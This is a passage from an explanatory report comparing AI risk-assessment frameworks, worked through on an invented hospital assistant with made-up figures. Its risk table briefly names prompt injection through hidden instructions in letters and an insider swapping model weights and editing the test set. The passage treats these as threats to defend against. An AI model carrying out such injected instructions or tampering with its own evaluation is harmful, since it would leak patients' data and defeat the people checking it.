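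The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit those that deploy such agents. A hospital whose assistant only drafts replies for a nurse would need few of the practices. If the hospital let the assistant send messages and change appointments by itself, it would need at least the limits on access, the written scope and the means to switch the assistant off.

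The guidance does not specify how a developer should weigh outsiders' losses when deciding how much to spend on containment. Its reporting stage covers coordination with affected parties, but only after the harm has occurred. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work, along with an update to NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

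## The frameworks compared on one example system

Suppose the hospital can afford to improve only one of three safeguards around its assistant this year. It could choose by value-weighted coverage (Breier and colleagues' method), likelihood times impact, simulated loss or tiering by use. The numbers below are invented to show what each method's answer depends on, so the results are not advice on which safeguard to buy.

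### The inputs

The hospital lists four assets: the patient records, the fine-tuned weights (the model after further training on the archive), the drafted replies and the test set. Staff use the test set, which contains questions with approved answers, to check a retrained model before launch.

There are three controls. Access control limits who can open or change a patient record, and the same login system guards the folder that holds the weights and the test set. Document checks scan letters and records for hidden instructions before the model reads them. In clinician review, a nurse reads every draft before it goes out. The hospital already has this review, but the nurse has too little time for it.

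The last three columns of this table rate from 0 to 5 how much each control protects each asset.

| Asset | Value | Share of total | Access control | Document checks | Clinician review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 90 | 45% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 40 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafted replies | 60 | 30% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Test set | 10 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Access control and clinician review are half implemented (scores of 0.5), and document checks have barely begun (0.1). The hospital would choose one control, and the money would raise its score to 0.9. Over ten years, this would cost £500,000 for access control, £200,000 for document checks or £800,000 for clinician review, most of it for nurses' pay.

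Two of the methods also need a list of risks:

| What goes wrong | Control | Likelihood × impact | Events in ten years | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen staff login copies the records | Access control | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.5 | £200,000 to £20 million |
| Hidden instructions in a letter put one patient's details in another's reply | Document checks | 4 × 4 = 16 | 10 | £1,000 to £100,000 |
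| The model gets a dose wrong and the reply goes out | Clinician review | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | £100,000 to £10 million |
| An insider swaps the weights and edits the test set to hide it | Access control | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.01 | £1 million to £100 million |

Each improvement would halve the frequency of only the risks listed beside it. This is a simplification, because a nurse with more time might also notice another patient's details in a draft.

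### Value-weighted coverage: access control first

To keep the sums short, this example uses only proactive integrity, one of the six kinds of coverage that Breier and colleagues calculate. It also gives all three controls the same base weight, which cancels out, so a control's relative weight for an asset is its contribution divided by the sum of all three contributions. For the drafted replies, the relative weights are 1/10 for access control, 4/10 for document checks and 5/10 for clinician review.

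Multiplying each relative weight by the asset's share of the total value shows how much coverage a control could provide if the hospital implemented it fully:

access control = 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.64

document checks = 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.21

clinician review = 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15

Coverage starts at 0.416, and improving access control would raise it the most. An improvement of 0.4 there would add 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256. Document checks have more room to improve, and an improvement of 0.8 would add 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168. Improving clinician review by 0.4 would add 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06.

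The result depends on two small entries in the table of assets, which score access control's contribution to protecting the weights and the test set at 1 out of 5 each. No other control protects either asset, so access control gets all the relative weight for both. Raising both scores to 5 would change nothing, but lowering both to 0 would reduce the gain from access control to 0.39 × 0.4 = 0.156, and document checks would come first. The hospital's decision therefore depends on whether the assessor thinks access control protects these assets slightly or not at all.

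Ranking the measures by coverage added per pound also reverses their order. Each £100,000 spent on document checks adds about 0.08 to coverage, compared with about 0.05 for access control and less than 0.01 for clinician review.

### Likelihood times impact: document checks first

The hidden instructions score 16, the wrong dose 15, the stolen login 10 and the swapped weights 5. A hospital that addresses the highest-scoring risk first would pay for document checks.

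Changing one rating by one point can change this order. If the assessor rated the likelihood of hidden instructions at 3 instead of 4, the score would drop to 12 and clinician review would come first. The bands that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use wouldn't determine which comes first either, because 15 and 16 are both "high".

Their likelihood scale is also a poor fit for the risk that the assistant gets a dose wrong without being attacked, because the scale rates how hard an attack is to carry out. The hospital had to take the 3 for that risk from somewhere else, such as its own error records, and then compare it with a 4 that measures something different.

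This method also ranks risks rather than controls. Document checks would come first even if they hardly worked, because the score of 16 measures the risk before any control is applied. The hospital could rate the risks again as if each control were in place, but halving a risk's frequency might not move it down a level, and the control would then seem to do nothing.

### Simulated loss: clinician review first

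If the hospital wants only the average loss, it can skip ThreatFinderAI's simulation of random events and costs. Each range in the table of risks covers the middle 90% of losses on a log-normal curve, and the top of every range is 100 times the bottom. The average loss is then about 2.66 times the median. For the wrong dose:

median loss = √(£100,000 × £10 million) = £1 million

average loss = 2.66 × £1 million = £2.66 million

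average loss over ten years = 2 events × £2.66 million, or about £5.33 million before rounding

Clinician review would halve this loss, avoiding £2.66 million at a cost of £800,000 and leaving the hospital £1.86 million better off. Access control would halve the losses from stolen logins and swapped weights, avoiding £1.47 million and leaving the hospital £970,000 better off. Document checks, which ranked first under likelihood times impact, would avoid only £133,000 of losses at a cost of £200,000, leaving the hospital £67,000 worse off.

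The disagreement comes mostly from the impact ratings. A leak to one patient scores 4 and a wrong dose scores 5, but the median loss from a wrong dose is £1 million, a hundred times the £10,000 from a leak.

The ranking depends most on what share of wrong doses the nurse would stop. The example assumes half, but access control would come first if the share were just under a third, which seems plausible for someone reading hundreds of similar drafts. The order would also reverse if a stolen login led to a leak about once in 12 years instead of once in 20, and no hospital has good enough records to tell those two rates apart.

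ThreatFinderAI's "expected" total is the median of all the runs, not the average. In about 60% of ten-year runs, neither a stolen login nor a swap of the weights would happen, so the median for those two risks is zero with or without better access control. A manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that £500,000 had bought nothing. For rare and expensive events, the hospital should use the average and look at the worst runs separately.

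### Tiering by use: clinician review first again

The bank examiners' framework has no formula, so this example uses an invented rule. Each use starts at low, medium or high risk according to the worst harm a failure could cause, and drops one level if a person approves every output before it takes effect and has enough time to check it. Drafting medical advice starts at high because a wrong dose can kill. Proper clinician review would lower it to medium. Review is the first priority because neither of the other controls would change the level.

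A single new permission would reverse this ranking, although a small change in any one number would not. If an engineer let the assistant update patient records by itself, those updates would bypass the nurse, and the use would stay rated high however carefully the nurse read the drafts. Access control would then come first because it could remove that permission.

Like the real framework, the rule can lead to circular reasoning. According to the OCC, uses with higher consequences may need more direct human oversight, but the degree of oversight may also help decide the classification. A hospital could rate the assistant as medium because a nurse checks the drafts, then decide that a medium use does not need much checking. It would be safer to set the level as if nobody were checking, then choose the controls, and only then record the lower level.

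### What the methods share and where they differ

| | Value-weighted coverage | Likelihood × impact | Simulated loss | Tiering by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that comes first | Access control | Document checks | Clinician review | Clinician review |
| What the team lists first | Assets | Scope, then assets | A key asset and its most important security property | Uses |
| Is likelihood an input? | No | Yes, from 1 to 5 | Yes, as events over a period | Not as a separate factor |
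| Does it price controls? | Yes, in an optional step | No | No, but losses are in money | No |
| Whose losses count? | The organisation's | Left to the assessor | The organisation's | The bank's and its customers' |

The second column describes the method of Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz. Their software locks each stage until the user has finished the previous one, so the user has to complete the list of assets before starting on threats. The last column follows the factors in Morrison Foerster's summary, which include the impact on customers.

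Three of the four methods therefore begin with the same list of assets, or come to it almost immediately, yet they choose three different controls. The differences arise later, when someone has to estimate how likely an event is, how much it would cost and how well a control would work.

In this example, the hospital can use the disagreement between methods to decide what to investigate. Value-weighted coverage and simulated loss disagree partly because only one accounts for how often things go wrong. A nurse could check 200 old drafts for wrong doses in a day or two, and the hospital would learn more from that than from another round of ratings.

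The choice also depends on whose losses are counted. Document checks lose money in the simulation because a leaked record costs the hospital so little. But a leak also harms the patient whose details went to a stranger, and the hospital may never pay for that harm. The checks would prevent five leaks in ten years. They would be worth their price to the hospital and patients together if each leak cost the patient more than about £13,400 that the hospital never had to pay. An assessor can include the patient's loss under any of the methods, but two of them start from what matters to the organisation, so an assessor in a hurry would probably leave it out.

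The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI mostly changes risks that a bank already has. The hospital could follow the same advice by recording the assistant's wrong doses alongside those of its doctors and nurses. If staff who write replies without the assistant make just as many mistakes, the case for clinician review applies to their replies too.

### How far assessors agree

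All of these results changed when one or two inputs changed by an amount two sensible people might easily disagree about. The level of agreement between independent assessors is therefore one of the most important facts about any of these methods, but researchers have hardly measured it.

A small disagreement can have a large effect. Suppose every assessor has a one-in-three chance of rating the likelihood of hidden instructions at 3 instead of 4, and that they agree about everything else. The chance that two assessors would put different controls first is:

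2 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 44%

The ThreatFinderAI user study comes closest to a test. According to *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, the seven participants agreed with the specialists on the assets and on which security properties mattered, but three participants missed some of the relevant threats.

This suggests that people agree more easily on what is valuable than on what could happen to it, which slightly supports the asset-based approach. But the healthcare platform's managers considered confidentiality vital, and anyone who learned that from the briefing would have found it easy to choose the right property. The study also did not compare ratings of value, likelihood or cost, the inputs that reversed the order in the hospital example.

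The evaluation of FRAME cannot fill the gap because its three specialists answered as a group, even though *FRAME* describes the result as "independent agreement". In their discussion, the specialists suggested one practical improvement, which was for the questionnaire to ask how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system is more likely to notice an attacker who sends thousands. Without that question, two assessors could rate the same attack quite differently if only one of them considered the number of queries.

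Studies of people using older methods give some reason to expect analysts to disagree. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, whose own study appears below, cite research by Scandariato and others which found that STRIDE took a long time and that analysts using it tended to miss threats. Two analysts who each miss some threats will probably miss different ones.

A hospital can run its own test with little effort by asking three people to fill in the tables separately before they meet, then checking whether they would all have bought the same control. If they would, their disagreements about individual numbers matter much less.

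### What practitioners think of the methods

In Microsoft's early survey of 28 businesses, most did not have the tools to secure machine learning. Several methods now exist, so researchers can study whether working teams find them useful.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, did this at one small company. Its system has much in common with the hospital's. Language models read customers' emails and attached PDFs and help produce market reports for each customer. The full design has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows between them.

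The team looked for suitable methods in June 2025. Its search returned 337 papers, of which 137 survived a reading of titles and abstracts and only eight survived a full reading. The team picked three methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, models, environment and processes, and lists STRIDE threats and possible controls for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
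- ThreatFinderAI matches the assets in a diagram with catalogues of threats.

The researchers applied all three methods to the parts of the system that use language models, and compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for such systems. Each method found some of the relevant threats, but they differed considerably in which threats they found and in how abstract their results were. In particular, they gave limited help with flaws in software from outside suppliers and with security problems that involve people.

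Both gaps would matter to the hospital, because its model came from an outside supplier and its main safeguard is a nurse who may be too busy to read properly. A team that used only one of these methods could produce a long list of threats and still pay little attention to the supplier or the nurse.

Two of the three methods start from assets and one starts from attacks, so the study is a rare side-by-side trial of the two approaches on a real system. It is too small to show which approach is better. The same researchers applied every method, and they presumably knew the system better by the last one. Comparing the results with OWASP's list also favors methods that find well-known risks. ThreatFinderAI can draw on another OWASP catalogue, which may give it some advantage.

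Seven members of the company's development team then read a report that described the methods, the threats each had found and how much of OWASP's list each had covered. They rated every method on seven statements, using a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". One statement was that the method had found threats the team would probably have missed, and another was that it had suggested clear ways to deal with them. The researchers also asked which threats were the most valuable and what would have to change before the team could adopt a method.

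It is sensible to ask whether the team would have missed a threat, because a method that only confirms what everyone knows isn't worth much of their time. But the seven judged finished results without having used the methods themselves, so they could only guess at the effort involved. The opinions of seven colleagues at one company also can't show how common those opinions are elsewhere.

### A language model as the assessor's assistant

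A hospital with few specialists might ask a language model to do part of the assessment. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) tried this for self-driving forestry machines, with 12 safety and security specialists in a project on farming and forestry technology.

The researchers first interviewed three of the specialists about what such a tool should do. They then built one on Llama 2 7B, a model small enough to run on local computers, so that confidential documents did not have to leave the project. They gave the tool 33 PDF files to search, including a finished risk assessment from the railway industry. All 12 specialists tried it for 10 to 15 minutes each and typed 65 prompts in total, including 23 attempts to improve an earlier prompt.

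Identifying assets and identifying threats were the two most common uses, and each came up seven times. This is weak evidence that specialists want help with assets, because the researchers had offered an optional first prompt asking for the main assets.

The specialists also judged a complete risk assessment that the model had written. None found it trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and nine noticed missing information, such as a description of the system or a named owner for each asset. Some of the risk scores seemed arbitrary and had no sensible explanation.

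The model's list of assets mixed functions with physical parts and ways of using the machines, although IEC 62443, the standard the project followed, treats a system's core functions as its primary assets. ANSSI's method separates business assets from supporting assets to avoid this confusion. The mistake would also cause errors in later steps, since a team that lists "drone" next to "navigation" may count the same loss twice.

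Many of the entries were also too general, such as "software component". One specialist with 30 years' experience saw this as an advantage, because people who concentrate on unusual risks can overlook obvious ones. The same specialist warned that the tool would be dangerous if somebody with no security knowledge trusted it blindly.

Despite these complaints, ten of the 12 said they would use the tool in their work. Nine specialists liked the idea of having the model criticise an assessment that a person had already written, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes and a good one may reveal a gap. Three pointed out that checking a model's work also takes time.

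The models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, because they are far stronger than Llama 2 7B, which was small even when the study took place. The division of work may last longer than these mistakes, because a hospital still has to decide for itself what it values and how much risk it will accept. The OCC worked in a similar way on its framework for bank examiners. It prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

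The forestry study did not compare the tool with specialists working alone, so it cannot show whether the tool saved time or found more risks. Because the model's answers varied, the researchers ran each prompt five times and chose the most representative response. They did not report how much the five answers differed, which would have been a simple measure of the model's consistency. A hospital that ran a prompt only once might get a worse answer than the specialists saw.

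### Whether frameworks prevent incidents

No published study seems to link the use of any of these frameworks to fewer or cheaper incidents. The evaluations of ThreatFinderAI and FRAME, the trial at the small company and the forestry study all stopped at the assessment, without following a system afterwards to see what went wrong.

Serious incidents are rare at any one organisation, which makes such a study difficult. Take the hospital's wrong doses, at two in ten years, and suppose that a framework would halve them by leading hospitals to choose better controls. Researchers want to compare hospitals that use the framework with hospitals that don't, and to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. A standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of hospitals needed in each group for one year:

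7.85 × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 236

Following the hospitals for five years would reduce this to about 48 in each group, but they would probably replace their models several times during the study. If the framework prevented only a quarter of the wrong doses, the one-year figure would rise to about 1,100 in each group.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting something more common, such as wrong doses that a nurse catches before the reply goes out. A hospital might find 50 of those in a year. But a nurse with more time would catch more mistakes, so the hospitals with the best review could appear to have the worst assistants. An independent clinician could avoid this problem by checking the same number of randomly chosen drafts at every hospital, before and after the nurse reads them.
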